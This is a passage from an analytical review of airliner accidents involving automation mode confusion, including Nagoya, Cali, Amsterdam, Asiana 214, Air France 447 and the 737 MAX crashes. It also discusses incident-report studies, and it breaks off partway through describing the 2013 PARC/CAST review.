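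Three years later, on 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300-600R crashed at Nagoya after a similar conflict, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. According to the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, the co-pilot was flying the approach by hand when he accidentally operated the go-around lever on the throttles. Thrust increased and the aircraft rose above the approach path, so he pushed the control column forward to get back down. The pilots then engaged the autopilot, which was still in go-around mode and countered his push by moving the stabiliser towards its nose-up limit.

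The Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) covers the accident. Flight recorder data show which modes were active and that the elevators and stabiliser moved in opposite directions. The annunciator displayed go-around, and the voice recording shows that the captain knew this mode was active. He told the co-pilot that the co-pilot had triggered the lever, told him to disengage it, and later pointed out that he was still in go-around mode. The crew therefore correctly understood which mode was active.

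The pilots' actions strongly suggest that they did not understand how to leave that mode, or what the autopilot would do if the co-pilot kept pushing. He continued to push at the captain's urging, which would make little sense if either had realised that the stabiliser was moving against him. A firm push on the column did not disconnect the autopilot on this aircraft, at least in go-around mode, but it does on some others, so experience could have encouraged the mistake.

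The stabiliser remained far out of position even after the crew disconnected the autopilot. With the wing close to stalling, an automatic protection then added thrust, which tends to push the nose up when the engines are mounted below the wing. The captain took over, could not hold the nose down, and tried to go around. The aircraft climbed steeply, lost speed and stalled less than two minutes after the co-pilot touched the lever.

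Investigators attributed the accident to more than a misunderstanding. The commission criticised the design of the flight-control computers as well as pilot error and poor training, according to the FlightGlobal report *Japan blames Airbus and China Airlines for 1994 Nagoya airport*. It also found that the captain's delay in taking control had made things worse, according to *A306, vicinity Nagoya Japan, 1994*. An earlier takeover might have saved the aircraft even if neither pilot had understood the mode, because the stabiliser would have had less time to move.

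The display showed the mode more clearly than it showed what the stabiliser was doing. The pilots could in principle have seen the stabiliser's position on the trim wheel and indicator between them, but they had no active warning that the stabiliser and elevators were working against each other. The mode label did not show how much the autopilot was correcting, as in Norman's fuel-leak case, or that the nose-up trim would remain after the autopilot disconnected.

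### Cali: one letter and two beacons

American Airlines flight 965, a Boeing 757 from Miami, hit a mountain during its descent near Cali, Colombia, on 20 December 1995, killing 159 of the 163 people on board. The automation had acted on the name of a beacon, rather than on a mode as in the A320 and A300 accidents.

The flight had left Miami about two hours late. As it approached from the north, the controller offered the crew a straight-in landing on runway 19, and the captain accepted and said they would need a lower altitude right away. Aeronautica Civil's *Cali Accident Report* (1996) records an exchange that was already somewhat confused. The controller cleared the flight for an arrival named after Rozo, a beacon near the runway, and asked the crew to report passing Tulua, a beacon farther north. The captain asked whether they could go directly to Rozo and then fly the Rozo arrival. The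 controller agreed, but again asked for a report at Tulua.

The approach chart identified Rozo by the letter "R", but in the aircraft's navigation database "R" retrieved Romeo, a beacon well over 100 miles away near Bogotá. Rozo was stored under its full name. The two beacons shared a radio frequency as well as an identifier (Aviation Safety Network, *Accident Boeing 757-223 N651AA, Wednesday 20 December 1995*). When the captain entered "R" and executed the change, the aircraft turned left towards Romeo.

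Investigators established the stored destination from data they recovered from the flight management computer. The belief that "R" meant Rozo is inferred from the chart, the captain's request to go there and the key he pressed. It is hard to think of another reason for the entry, since nothing about the flight called for a trip to Bogotá. The navigation display would have shown the new course heading left before the captain confirmed it. The airline's procedures required the pilots to check such changes with each other, but the crew did not.

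An earlier entry had also removed Tulua from the displayed route. A few minutes before, the captain had told the first officer that he had "put direct Cali for you in there". When a pilot selected a direct course, the computer dropped the intermediate points. The captain seems to have thought Tulua was still ahead. At 21:40 he told the controller they were 38 miles north of Cali and asked whether they should go to Tulua and then to Rozo. Going by the distances Aeronautica Civil gives, the aircraft was already about five miles past Tulua.

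The crew noticed the wrong turn, but according to the Aviation Safety Network, 87 seconds passed before they selected a heading manually and began turning right. By then the aircraft was over the mountains east of the valley, still descending with its speedbrakes out. The captain complained that he could not get Tulua "for some reason", and the pilots agreed to head for Rozo instead. The ground proximity warning sounded 13 seconds before the voice recording ended. The pilots applied full power and raised the nose, but did not retract the speedbrakes.

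The one-letter database entry therefore does not explain the crash by itself. If the crew had stopped the descent when they became unsure of their position, they would have had time to sort out the entry. Aeronautica Civil's *Probable Cause* lists inadequate planning and use of automation, failure to abandon the approach, loss of awareness of terrain and beacons, and failure to return to basic radio navigation when the computer's guidance became confusing. The investigators treated the differing names and the disappearing route points as contributing factors.

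The first officer had never flown to Cali, but the captain had been there 13 times, which may have made him more comfortable accepting a faster arrival. Both had more than 2,200 hours on this type of aircraft and its close relative, so inexperience with the computer is a poor explanation. Even someone who uses a system every day can make a mistake when one entry breaks the usual pattern.

### Thrust that pilots expected to return

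An autothrottle that has stopped holding speed may give no sign of it until the aircraft needs more thrust, whereas a wrong turn is visible on a map. The autothrottle's mode can also affect the autopilot. Rosenkrans presents the 1979 stall of an Aeromexico DC-10 over Luxembourg as an example of incorrect mode selection. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) thought the captain might have pulled a speed knob, intentionally or not, while setting a new speed. That would have switched the autothrottle to holding airspeed and made the autopilot revert to holding a rate of climb. The autopilot then kept raising the nose to maintain a climb that the engines could not sustain.

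The pilots of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 did not select the autothrottle mode that reduced thrust. On 25 February 2009, the Boeing 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam at nearly 2,000 feet when its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, gave a reading of minus 8 feet. The autothrottle used this altimeter, so it switched to the mode that closes the throttles for landing, as if the aircraft were touching down. The crash killed nine people, including all three pilots in the cockpit.

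The Dutch Safety Board established the false reading, the mode and the throttle position from recorded data, but did not find the cause of the altimeter fault. The first officer was flying from the right-hand seat with the right-hand autopilot, which took its height from the right altimeter. That altimeter was working, so the autopilot kept following the approach path correctly while the autothrottle behaved as if the aircraft had reached the runway. Pilots could not have learned from the manuals that the autothrottle depended on the left altimeter even when the right-hand autopilot was flying.

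The captain's display showed minus 8 feet, and the annunciator showed "RETARD". The label was accurate but ambiguous, because on the 737 it also appears in some ordinary descents when the throttles move back to idle. The controller had directed the aircraft onto the approach from above, so the crew needed to descend and slow down at the same time and would have expected idle thrust. They had selected 144 knots and apparently believed the autothrottle would add thrust when the aircraft slowed to that speed. Their belief is inferred, but it fits everything they did until the stall warning.

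The speed fell below 144 knots, and the throttles stayed closed. The autopilot kept raising the nose to hold the approach path, which slowed the aircraft further. When the stall warning began at about 460 feet, the first officer pushed the throttles forward. The captain then took control, and the autothrottle, still in its landing mode, moved the throttles back to idle. The crew did not apply full thrust until nine seconds after the warning began, and by then the aircraft had stalled. At that point, a pilot could know that the speed was low without knowing why the throttles would not stay forward.

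The Dutch investigators also blamed the unstabilised approach. At 1,000 feet the aircraft's speed, thrust and configuration were not yet settled for landing, and the crew should have gone around. They could see the airspeed and pitch. The first officer was still in supervised training, so the captain was instructing as well as monitoring, and the crew were working through the landing checklist late in the approach. The altimeter fault had also occurred on two of the aircraft's recent landings, without an accident. This suggests alert crews could recover from it, although those crews did not face the same approach.

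Asiana flight 214 crashed at San Francisco on 6 July 2013 after its pilot manually closed the throttles. The Boeing 777 had become too high on a visual approach in good weather, with the runway's electronic glide path out of service. The pilot flying, an experienced captain who was training on the 777, selected "flight level change", a mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the panel. That altitude was 3,000 feet, set in case of a go-around. The aircraft was below it, so the automation began to climb.

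The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles back to idle. In flight level change mode, overriding the throttles this way put the autothrottle into HOLD, which leaves them where the pilot put them. The annunciator showed "HOLD", but according to the NTSB, the pilot, his instructor and the observer in the cockpit all missed the change. The aircraft passed 500 feet at its target speed of 137 knots, but was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute with the engines still at idle. It slowed to about 103 knots and hit the seawall short of the runway, killing three passengers.

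The pilot survived and told investigators that he had expected the autothrottle to protect the speed. This is therefore the best-supported belief in the five accidents, though people interviewed after a crash may misremember or rationalize their actions. The belief was understandable, because the 777's autothrottle can add thrust automatically in many situations when the speed gets too low, but not when it is in HOLD. The autothrottle would have gone back to holding speed if both flight directors had been off at the same time, but the instructor's was still on.

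The NTSB found that the probable cause was a badly managed descent, the unintended loss of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and a late decision to go around. It said the contributing factors included complicated automation that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had not described adequately, poor communication between the pilots, too little training in visual approaches, inadequate supervision by the instructor, and fatigue. The flight from Seoul had taken place overnight by the crew's body clocks, and tiredness may have made both the mode and the speed harder to notice.

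### Comparing the two autothrottle accidents

Silva and Hansman's *Divergence Between the Human State Assumption and Actual Aircraft System State* offers a useful way to compare the Amsterdam and San Francisco accidents. It defines divergence as an inconsistency between the state an operator assumes a system is in and its actual state, when the inconsistency is large enough to affect the outcome. Its model traces how information passes from the system to the pilot, who processes it and forms an assumption about the state, so an analyst can ask where the process failed.

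Silva's thesis applies the model to eleven cases of automation mode confusion, eight of which involve the autothrottle. The other three ended in controlled flight into terrain. Because the cases were selected for study, they do not establish the autothrottle's share of all mode confusion. The method is better suited to comparing how events developed. For the autothrottle cases, the thesis examines when the crew's assumption diverged from the actual state, when the two converged again, when recovery began, and when any impact occurred.

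At Amsterdam, the divergence began when a sensor fault caused an indirect mode change. This had no obvious effect at first because the crew wanted idle thrust. At San Francisco, it began when the pilot closed the throttles, and idle thrust was again appropriate at first because the aircraft was high. In both cases, the aircraft could behave as the crew expected until its speed fell below the target. Until then, the mode label was the main evidence available to the pilots that thrust would not return.

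The Amsterdam crew learned from the stall warning, at about 460 feet, that the aircraft was about to stall. Even then, they seem to have understood only part of the situation. The throttles moved back to idle, which suggests that nobody had yet taken account of the active landing mode. At San Francisco, at least one pilot noticed the low speed and path at about 200 feet, but the crew did not start the go-around until the aircraft was below 100 feet, when it was too low and slow to complete one.

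The mistaken expectations also had different sources. The manuals did not describe the connection between the left altimeter and the autothrottle, so a Turkish Airlines pilot who knew all the published rules could still have been misled. The Asiana pilot caused the mode change himself and misunderstood a rule that he could in principle have learned. More training on HOLD might therefore have helped him, whereas the Turkish Airlines crew would first have needed to be told about the altimeter. Both crews would have caught the problem by watching the airspeed.

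### Which accidents were failures of communication

Reuss's description of the Interflug incident as disrupted communication could apply in some sense to every accident in this group. It is most informative where the automation interpreted an instruction differently from how the pilot meant it, or had information the pilot needed but did not present it clearly. It is less helpful where the pilots had the information and did not act on it.

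The Amsterdam accident fits the description best. The aircraft had given the crew a wrong height, but they had no reason to connect it with thrust, and "RETARD" could mean either a landing or an ordinary reduction to idle. An explicit message that the autothrottle had begun the landing flare at 2,000 feet would very probably have led them to intervene. The crew had other ways to notice the danger and should have abandoned the approach, but the display still did not make clear what the autothrottle was doing.

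The "R" at Cali is an equally good example of failed communication, but it explains less of the accident. In the database, the letter stood for a different place from the one the captain meant. The misunderstanding put the aircraft over the mountains, but the crew kept descending for more than a minute after they noticed the turn, while unsure where they were.

The Strasbourg crash belongs with these cases if the captain thought he was entering an angle. It also fits reasonably well if he copied the briefed number without its units, because the panel accepted "33" in a form that looked almost the same as what he intended. If the panel corrupted a correct entry, the accident began with a mechanical failure, and the only communication problem was the weak warning that followed. The evidence is not enough to choose confidently between the first two explanations.

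The captain at Nagoya named the mode aloud, so the automation had communicated it. But the crew did not understand the stabiliser's movement and had no quick way to stop it. "Conflict over control" is therefore a more exact description, although better information about the trim might have ended the conflict sooner.

A mismatch between the automation and the pilot's beliefs explains the San Francisco accident less well than the others. The pilot did misunderstand HOLD mode, and he might have watched the speed more closely if he had known that the autothrottle would not protect it. But the approach was already unstable, three pilots could see the airspeed, and any of them could have called for a go-around without knowing the autothrottle's mode.

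## Accident reports: Air France 447 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Writers on automation often discuss the crashes of Air France flight 447 in 2009, Lion Air flight 610 in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in 2019. All three began with faulty sensor readings, which the flight computers were using before any pilot had formed a false belief. All the pilots died, so none could be asked what they had believed.

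### Air France 447: three speeds that disagreed

Flight 447, an Airbus A330 carrying 228 people, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009. Shortly after 02:00 UTC, at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, the captain went to rest and left two co-pilots in charge. About eight minutes later the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after that, killing everyone on board.

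*Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation agency BEA, traces the disconnection to ice crystals that probably blocked the pitot probes. These forward-facing tubes take in the oncoming air, and the computers calculate the airspeed from the pressure inside them. A blockage lowers the measured pressure, so the calculated speed is too low. In the BEA's example, ice that cuts the calculated Mach number from 0.8 to 0.3 reduces the indicated airspeed from 272 knots to 97. It also lowers the indicated altitude by about 300 feet, because the computers use the Mach number to correct the altitude. The ice generally clears within a minute or two.

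The A330 has three separate airspeed measurements, and its flight control computers normally use the middle one. If one value differs too much from the others, the computers discard it and average the remaining two. If those two also disagree, the computers reject all three. To detect blocked probes, they also check for a drop of more than 30 knots within one second.

When the speeds fail these checks, the computers change the control law, the set of rules that converts movements of the pilot's sidestick into movements of the control surfaces. Under normal law, the aircraft will not stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. Flight 447 switched to a version of alternate law that lacks this protection. The aircraft still responded to fore-and-aft movements of the stick much as before, but sideways movements now moved the roll control surfaces directly, which was unfamiliar to the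 pilots.

From the first seconds, the computers held more information about the problem than the cockpit displayed:

| Time | What the computers registered | What the crew saw and heard |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | Two measured speeds had dropped suddenly; flight controls changed to alternate law | Autopilot-off alarm; a maximum speed on the message screen; no message about airspeed |
| 2:10:08 | Too few consistent speeds to run the autothrust or flight director | Autothrust-off message; flight director bars gone |
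| 2:10:10 to 2:10:13 | Angle of attack above the stall-warning threshold | Two fragments of the stall warning |
| 2:10:26 | Speeds consistent enough to run the flight director, now in vertical-speed mode with a target of +6,000 ft/min | Bars back on the display; a different mode on the annunciator |
| 2:10:51 | Angle of attack above the threshold again | A voice calling "stall", a cricket sound and a general warning light; no stall speed marked on the speed scale |
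| About 2:11:45 | All measured speeds below 60 knots; angle-of-attack values classed as invalid | The stall warning stopped |

The flight control computers had, in effect, already identified the problem, but no message showed the pilots what it was. The screen listed its consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and autothrust and the change to alternate law, and the order of the list kept changing as new items took priority. One message listed protections as lost, although at least one, the limit on load factor, was still working. The only speed on the screen was a maximum, which could have led the pilots to think that the danger was flying too fast.

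Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the pilot not flying said "we've lost the speeds", and then read out the change to alternate law. But neither pilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, which would have had them hold a set pitch and thrust and switch off the flight directors. The BEA could not be sure how much they had understood. The pilot not flying may have meant only that the speed limits had disappeared from the airspeed scale.

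Losing the airspeed readings did not by itself endanger the aircraft. The BEA simulated the flight without the pilot's inputs and found that the aircraft would have rolled slowly to the left, with little change in pitch or altitude. On the actual flight, the pilot flying pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft lost speed as it climbed, at up to 7,000 feet per minute, to about 38,000 feet. The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for 29 seconds and had been correct again for about 15 seconds when the sustained stall warning began.

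### Why the stall warning stopped

The A330 has sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, but the pilots had no direct display of it. In alternate law, they had a warning that sounds when the highest valid reading passes a threshold. The threshold falls as the Mach number rises, and in cruise at Mach 0.8 it is only about 1.5 degrees above the normal angle.

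False speeds interfered with this warning twice. In the first seconds, the blocked probes gave such low Mach numbers that the threshold jumped to about 10 degrees. A warning that should have lasted around five seconds stopped after less than one, returned for a fraction of a second and stopped again. The pilot not flying asked "what is that?"

The later interruption followed from a design rule. When all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, because the sensors need enough airflow to work properly. This prevents false alarms. The conditions for a warning were therefore:

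at least one measured airspeed of 60 knots or more, **and** a valid angle of attack above the threshold

The rule that silences the stall warning below 60 knots works well if an aircraft that slow is on the runway. Flight 447 was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute with its nose still up and an angle of attack above 40 degrees. The warning was silent even though the aircraft was more deeply stalled than when the warning began.

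The correct action was to lower the nose, but this could bring the measured speed back above 60 knots, which made the angle-of-attack reading valid again and restarted the stall warning. Pulling back, which was the wrong action, could stop the warning. It came back ten times before the end of the flight, and at least twice the pilot flying responded by pulling the nose up.

This reversal probably came too late to be the main cause of the accident. The warning had already sounded continuously for 54 seconds, during which lowering the nose would have worked and would not have set off any new alarm. The BEA thought recovery was probably no longer possible by the time the warning stopped. The 60-knot rule did make things harder for the captain, who returned to the cockpit just as the warning stopped and had to work out what was wrong when neither of his colleagues knew.

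### What the flight director bars showed

The A330's flight director shows its guidance as two crossed bars and needs at least two valid speed readings. With fewer, the bars disappear but the system stays switched on, and the bars reappear about a second after the speeds agree again. The autopilot and autothrust, however, come back only when a pilot presses a button.

Before the probes iced up, the flight director bars showed the pilots how to hold cruising altitude. When the bars returned at 2:10:26, they were in vertical-speed mode, with a target climb rate of 6,000 feet per minute, about the aircraft's rate at the time. The target later became 1,400 feet per minute. As the stall warning sounded, the horizontal bar indicated that the nose should be raised slightly.

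The annunciator displayed the new mode, but neither pilot read it out. The BEA thought the pilot flying was probably following the flight director bar because he believed it would take him back to his cruising level. If so, this was the same kind of mode confusion as in the autothrottle accidents. It might have done more harm here, because a pilot who trusts the bars has a reason to think the stall warning is false.

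The evidence for this is indirect. The recorder did not store the position of the bars or the speed on the right-hand display, so investigators had to calculate both, and for some periods they could give only a range. The aircraft symbol stayed close to the bar, on average a little above it. That is consistent with the pilot following the bar, but the BEA had other explanations for the same movements. One was that he may have remembered the 12.5-degree nose-up angle from the stall procedure for takeoff and forgotten that it did not apply at 38,000 feet.

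He may also have believed that the aircraft was going too fast. He reduced thrust just before the sustained warning began. About 50 seconds into the stall he said "I have the impression we have speed", pulled the throttles to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. The shaking caused by the stall could have misled him, because he had been taught that shaking could be a sign of either excessive speed or a stall. On the A330 it occurs only near a stall.

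On a conventional aircraft, a pilot has to hold the controls further back as the speed falls, and can feel a stall approaching. In alternate law the A330 needs no such pull, so the sidestick gave him little warning. The aircraft's stabiliser moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute. The stabiliser had also moved out of position in the Nagoya accident, but there it opposed the pilot's input instead of assisting it.

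### Knowledge that training had not kept alive

Air France had taught both co-pilots about alternate law and stalls, but they had practised stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions when they qualified on the smaller A320. The pilot flying qualified on it in 2004 and his colleague in 1998. The simulator sessions took place at about 10,000 feet, where the margin before the stall warning is larger, and the pilots knew in advance what would happen.

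Both pilots had practised the procedure for unreliable airspeed in the previous six months or so, but at low altitude and without the stream of messages they saw over the Atlantic. They had learned to connect the procedure with one set of symptoms and then met another, so it would be too simple to say they had forgotten it. The BEA found the same difficulty among other airline crews in seventeen comparable events. Crews rarely called for the procedure, and many who heard the stall warning thought it inconsistent with the situation.

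Those events are also evidence that the mismatch between what the automation represented and what the pilots believed does not fully explain the accident. Other crews faced similar false speeds and messages and the same unexplained change of control law, and mostly kept the aircraft level or descended. Even without a correct diagnosis, a pilot could have stayed safe by holding the existing pitch and thrust, so the lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude matters at least as much as the missing message. Poor coordination mattered too. The pilot not flying noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend, but returned to the message screen before the correction was complete.

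Startle is another possible explanation. The disconnection was sudden, at night, in turbulence, and the pilot flying was already uneasy about the weather. *Startled* (Ranaudo, 2019) suggests that cognitive lock-up after such a shock may explain why he kept pulling the nose up. But the BEA passage it quotes in support is about the first moments after the disconnection, before the aircraft had stalled. The BEA considered startle a good explanation for the size of those first inputs but found it harder to explain why they persisted. The possibilities it listed included attention taken up by the rolling motion and a half-conscious attempt to make the climb he had wanted to make earlier. The recordings do not provide enough evidence to conclude that a startle reaction lasted four minutes.

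### MCAS and the switch under the floor

The A330 took away a protection and continued to behave almost normally, whereas the 737 MAX had an extra function that moved the controls without pilot input. Boeing installed this function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), so that the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s when its nose was high (Creedy, 2019, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*). If the angle of attack was too large, MCAS tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down.

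On Lion Air flight 610, MCAS took the angle of attack from a single sensor on the left side, which gave wrong readings. The *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation committee, concluded that the crew lost control because MCAS relied on this faulty sensor alone and nobody had told them about the system. Neither the flight manual nor the training mentioned MCAS, according to The Phnom Penh Post's *Damning report issued Lion Air crash*.

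Omitting a function from the manual can leave pilots with an incomplete mental model. The way MCAS interacted with a safety device already on the 737 was a less obvious problem. Barshi, Degani and colleagues set out the rules for both systems in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* and compared them with what a pilot could be expected to know. Degani had earlier analysed his own cruise control in a similar way.

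Pilots can move the 737's stabiliser by turning a wheel in the cockpit or using thumb switches on the control column. The autopilot, MCAS and a function called speed trim can also move it by commanding the electric motor. In case an automatic function fails and keeps the motor running, a switch under the cockpit floor stops the motor when the pilot moves the column against the direction of the trim. If the autopilot wrongly pushes the nose down, the pilot can therefore stop it by pulling back, which is the natural reaction.

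MCAS could not work with this switch in operation. Its purpose was to push the nose down while the pilot was pulling back, so the switch would have stopped it every time. The designers disabled the switch whenever MCAS was active. The combined rule was:

pulling back stops nose-down trim, **unless** MCAS is commanding it

The rule is definite, but a pilot cannot use it without knowing which function is running the motor. With the same cockpit indications, the same column movement will stop the stabiliser on one occasion and do nothing on another. Barshi and colleagues call this apparent non-determinism.

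They explain the conflict by distinguishing several models of the same system. The designers begin with a conceptual model of what the system is for, which they turn into a machine model of how it works. An interface model contains what they expect the user to need, and the user model is the pilot's own mental model, which may fade with time or stress. The designers' and pilot's views of the switch each make sense separately. The designers saw disabling it as necessary for MCAS to do its job, while for the pilot this removed a defence against runaway trim without any sign that it had gone.

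Barshi and colleagues argue that comparing such models during design would expose conflicts early enough to fix them, for example with a display that names the function in control. This is plausible, but their analysis came after both crashes and covers a small, simplified part of the trim system. Boeing also disabled the switch on purpose, so it already knew the fact that the analysis uncovered. The comparison would have helped only if someone had then asked whether a pilot could cope with the result, and had considered the answer important enough to change the design.

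### Lion Air 610

The flight left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 and crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes later, killing all 189 people on board, according to *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*, a notice from the ATSB, the Australian agency that assisted the investigation. The crew were already in difficulty during the first part of the flight, before MCAS activated.

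Barshi and colleagues reconstruct the events from the pilots' point of view. As the nose lifted for takeoff, the captain's stick shaker began to vibrate his control column, warning of a stall, and it did not stop. The crew then received messages that the left and right sides disagreed about altitude and airspeed, and that something was wrong with the pressure in the control-feel system. The 737 dates from the 1960s and has largely separate instruments and computers for each pilot, so a crew can switch to the good side if one fails. But they first have to work out which side is good, and none of these messages identified the angle-of-attack sensor as the common source.

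The captain called for the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer did not respond. When the captain asked for the written checklist, the first officer had trouble finding it, and nothing suggests that they finished it. The first officer proposed retracting the flaps, as pilots ordinarily do after takeoff, and the captain agreed. MCAS could operate only with the flaps up, so retracting them allowed it to activate.

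MCAS then began moving the nose down. The captain ordered the flaps partly out again and used his thumb switches to trim the nose back up. Someone then raised the flaps again, and the transcript does not record why. Had they stayed out, MCAS would have remained inactive and the flight could have landed safely. A crew who knew that MCAS was inactive with the flaps out would have had a strong reason not to raise them.

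After each of 21 MCAS activations, the captain trimmed the stabiliser back to roughly where it should have been. This worked, although he did not know what he was responding to. He apparently never mentioned the trimming aloud, and may not have been fully conscious of doing it while the control column was shaking. When he asked the first officer to take over, the aircraft was in trim and flying normally. The first officer did not use the thumb switches enough to cancel the next activations, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

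So by the end, the two pilots also understood the aircraft differently. The captain had learned by feel a way of handling it that his colleague had not been told about. If they had communicated better, they might have kept using the captain's method long enough to land, even though neither could have explained why it was necessary.

A hidden function does not explain all of the first officer's difficulties. According to The Phnom Penh Post, the final report found that the crew had not managed the emergency effectively and had performed poorly in the past. Barshi and colleagues give more weight to fear. A stall warning a few feet above the ground means that a crash may be seconds away, and anxiety reduces the working memory needed to solve an unfamiliar problem. The transcript fits both explanations, so it cannot be used to determine whether the first officer was a weak pilot or an average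 one under extreme stress.

### Knowing about MCAS

On the previous flight of the aircraft that crashed as Lion Air 610, a different crew had similar trouble controlling the pitch. Their manual did not describe MCAS either, but they landed. Knowing about MCAS was evidently not essential to landing the aircraft, though one successful flight does not show what most crews would have done.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, after the Lion Air accident had made MCAS known. Barshi and colleagues write that the crew of flight 302 supposedly knew about the system and had refreshed their training in how to disable it. If so, telling pilots that a function exists does not ensure that they can recognise it and stop it in time. They still have to connect what they have read with a shaking control column and contradictory instrument readings.

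The comparison supports only limited conclusions, because the American NTSB and the French BEA both submitted comments disputing parts of the Ethiopian investigation's final report. The Lion Air accident is better evidence for the effect of missing information, because the omission from the manual is not in doubt in that case.

Air France pilots had been taught that the aircraft can stall in alternate law, but Lion Air pilots could not have learned from Boeing's material that raising the flaps would arm MCAS or that pulling back would not stop it. As in the two autothrottle accidents, more training could help mainly where instructors knew the rule themselves.

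### What certification assumed about the crew

When designers count on the crew to step in if a system fails, the safety assessment depends on predicting how the crew will respond. KNKT's report examines several such predictions in the certification of MCAS, including how long a crew would take to recognise a failure, how soon they would first respond, and whether they would trim out the forces it produced. It also examines the workload that a false activation would create. The NTSB made recommendations to the FAA about assumptions of pilot response in 2019, and the United States later reformed its certification process.

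The assumption that pilots would trim out the forces was reasonable, but it failed on Flight 610. The captain trimmed them out repeatedly and well, and an assessment based on pilots like him would have looked sound. The first officer, flying the same aircraft a moment later, did not trim them out. A stall warning had been active since takeoff, and both pilots had several other alerts to deal with, so a test in which MCAS was the only fault would be a poor guide to their chances.

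The BEA reached a similar conclusion about flight 447. The safety case for a loss of all airspeed readings relied on pilots first controlling the aircraft and then finding the right procedure. Engineers and regulators knew that probes could ice up, and Air France had fitted the first replacement probes to another aircraft the day before flight 447 took off. But because a procedure existed and earlier flights had ended safely, they considered the risk under control and had not noticed that crews hardly ever used the procedure.

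### How far the mismatch explains the crashes

For Air France 447, the mismatch between the automation's state and the pilots' beliefs explains much of what happened after the first few seconds. A pilot who knew that the flight director bars had changed mode and that the aircraft could now stall would have had much better reason to believe the stall warning. Researchers have since modelled the accident in epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, for much the same reason. The mismatch explains the initial climb less well, since the climb looks more like an abrupt reaction by someone unused to handling the aircraft at that altitude.

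The 737 MAX accidents raise a different problem, because a pilot's belief can be correct when the automation's representation is false. On Lion Air 610, a false angle-of-attack value led the left-hand computers to represent the aircraft as close to a stall. The captain agreed to raise the flaps, which suggests that he did not think it was, and he was right. Sharing the computers' representation would not have helped, since he would then have lowered the nose himself. He did not know how the automation would act on the false value.

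Xtra Aerospace, a Florida company, miscalibrated the sensor while refurbishing it, and the FAA later revoked its repair certificate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). Lion Air's maintenance staff did not catch the error. The crew of the previous flight left their written report of problems incomplete, and engineers did not correct the fault. The South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* reports that investigators thought the airline should have grounded the aircraft, and that they found 31 pages missing from that month's maintenance logs.

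Certification also failed. The Phnom Penh Post reported that international regulators found the FAA had lacked the staff and expertise to assess MCAS fully. Boeing's later changes suggest which faults were in the design. Boeing said that MCAS would now operate only if both angle-of-attack sensors agreed, would activate only once in response to a false reading, and could always be overridden with the control column. It also promised new manuals and training. Requiring the sensors to agree would probably have prevented the Lion Air accident even if the pilots had still never heard of MCAS.

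KNKT listed nine contributing factors and declined to single out a cause. Its chairman, Soerjanto Tjahjono, said that the crash might not have happened if any one of them had been absent, according to ANTARA's *Benang kusut penyebab jatuhnya Lion Air JT 610*. On that view, the pilots' missing knowledge was one of several necessary factors. The others are easier to document, because investigators could test a sensor and read a maintenance log but could only estimate what the first officer would have done if his manual had told him more.

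## Incident reports and pilot surveys

Researchers have mostly used pilots' own incident reports, cockpit observers' notes, and questionnaires to estimate how often mismatches between pilots and automation occur on flights that do not crash. Their estimates differ widely, partly because they counted different things.

### The FAA's 1996 review

After the Nagoya accident, an FAA team studied how crews worked with the automation on the airliners then in service, and published its conclusions in *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996). The team read accident reports, research papers and reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a confidential US database where crews and controllers can report problems without punishment. It also met airlines, manufacturers and pilots' associations. The team looked for errors and near misses as well as accidents,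 because it thought traditional ways of assessing safety often failed to pinpoint weaknesses before they caused a crash.

Pilots told the FAA team that they often wondered what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. The team heard concerns about mode awareness for every aircraft type in its study, which covered Boeing, Airbus, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker models. This is good evidence that the problem was not confined to one manufacturer's design, but it does not show how often the problem occurred, because people who meet a safety team are likely to talk about whatever worries them.

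Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, quotes percentages from the 1996 review. Incorrect settings were a factor in 28% of reports, improper use of systems in 15%, and lack of mode awareness in only 6%. According to the quoted passage, the last figure is low because people find it hard to report something they were not aware of. The categories also overlap. A pilot who enters a vertical speed believing it is an angle has both made an incorrect setting and misunderstood the mode.

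Two incidents in Gawron's list involved this mix-up on the A320 before the Strasbourg accident in January 1992. In July 1988, a crew approaching Gatwick had planned a three-degree descent but were in vertical-speed mode, and almost landed three miles short. In June 1990, a pilot approaching San Diego set 3,000 feet per minute instead of 3.0 degrees. The crew caught the error, but only after the aircraft had descended well below its minimum altitude. These incidents cannot establish what the Strasbourg captain was thinking, but they show that incident records can reveal a specific error before it causes a fatal accident, even when the records can't be used to calculate how often pilots make it.

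### The 2013 review and its percentages

PARC/CAST (2013), a joint working group of regulators, airlines, manufacturers, pilots and researchers, updated the 1996 review. Its members included Woods and Sarter. The group examined 26 accidents, 20 "major incidents" (events short of an accident that official investigators examined) and 734 ASRS reports filed up to 2007.

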